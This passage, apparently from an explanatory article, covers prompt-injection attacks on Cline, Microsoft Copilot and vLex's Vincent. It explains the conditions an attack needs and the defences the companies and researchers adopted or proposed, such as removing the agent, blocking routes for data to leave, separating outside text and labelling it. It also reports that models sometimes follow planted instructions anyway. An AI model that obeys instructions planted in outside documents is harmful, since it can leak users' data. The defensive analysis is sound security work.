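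An attack needs all three conditions, and the model must also follow the planted text or, as with Vincent, copy it. Removing any one condition therefore protects the user even when the model fails. Cline made the most thorough change by removing the agent altogether, which was easy because people can sort issues by hand. Microsoft's and vLex's products would be nearly useless if they couldn't read outside documents, so the companies had to block the ways data could get out.

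Reddy and Gujral recommend a stricter separation, in which Copilot would never put a stranger's email in the same input as internal documents. They also suggest labeling outside text and telling the model not to follow instructions in it. Separation is a much stronger measure, because models sometimes follow instructions in labeled text anyway. But it would interfere with some legitimate requests, such as comparing a supplier's offer with last year's contract, where Copilot needs to use both documents together.
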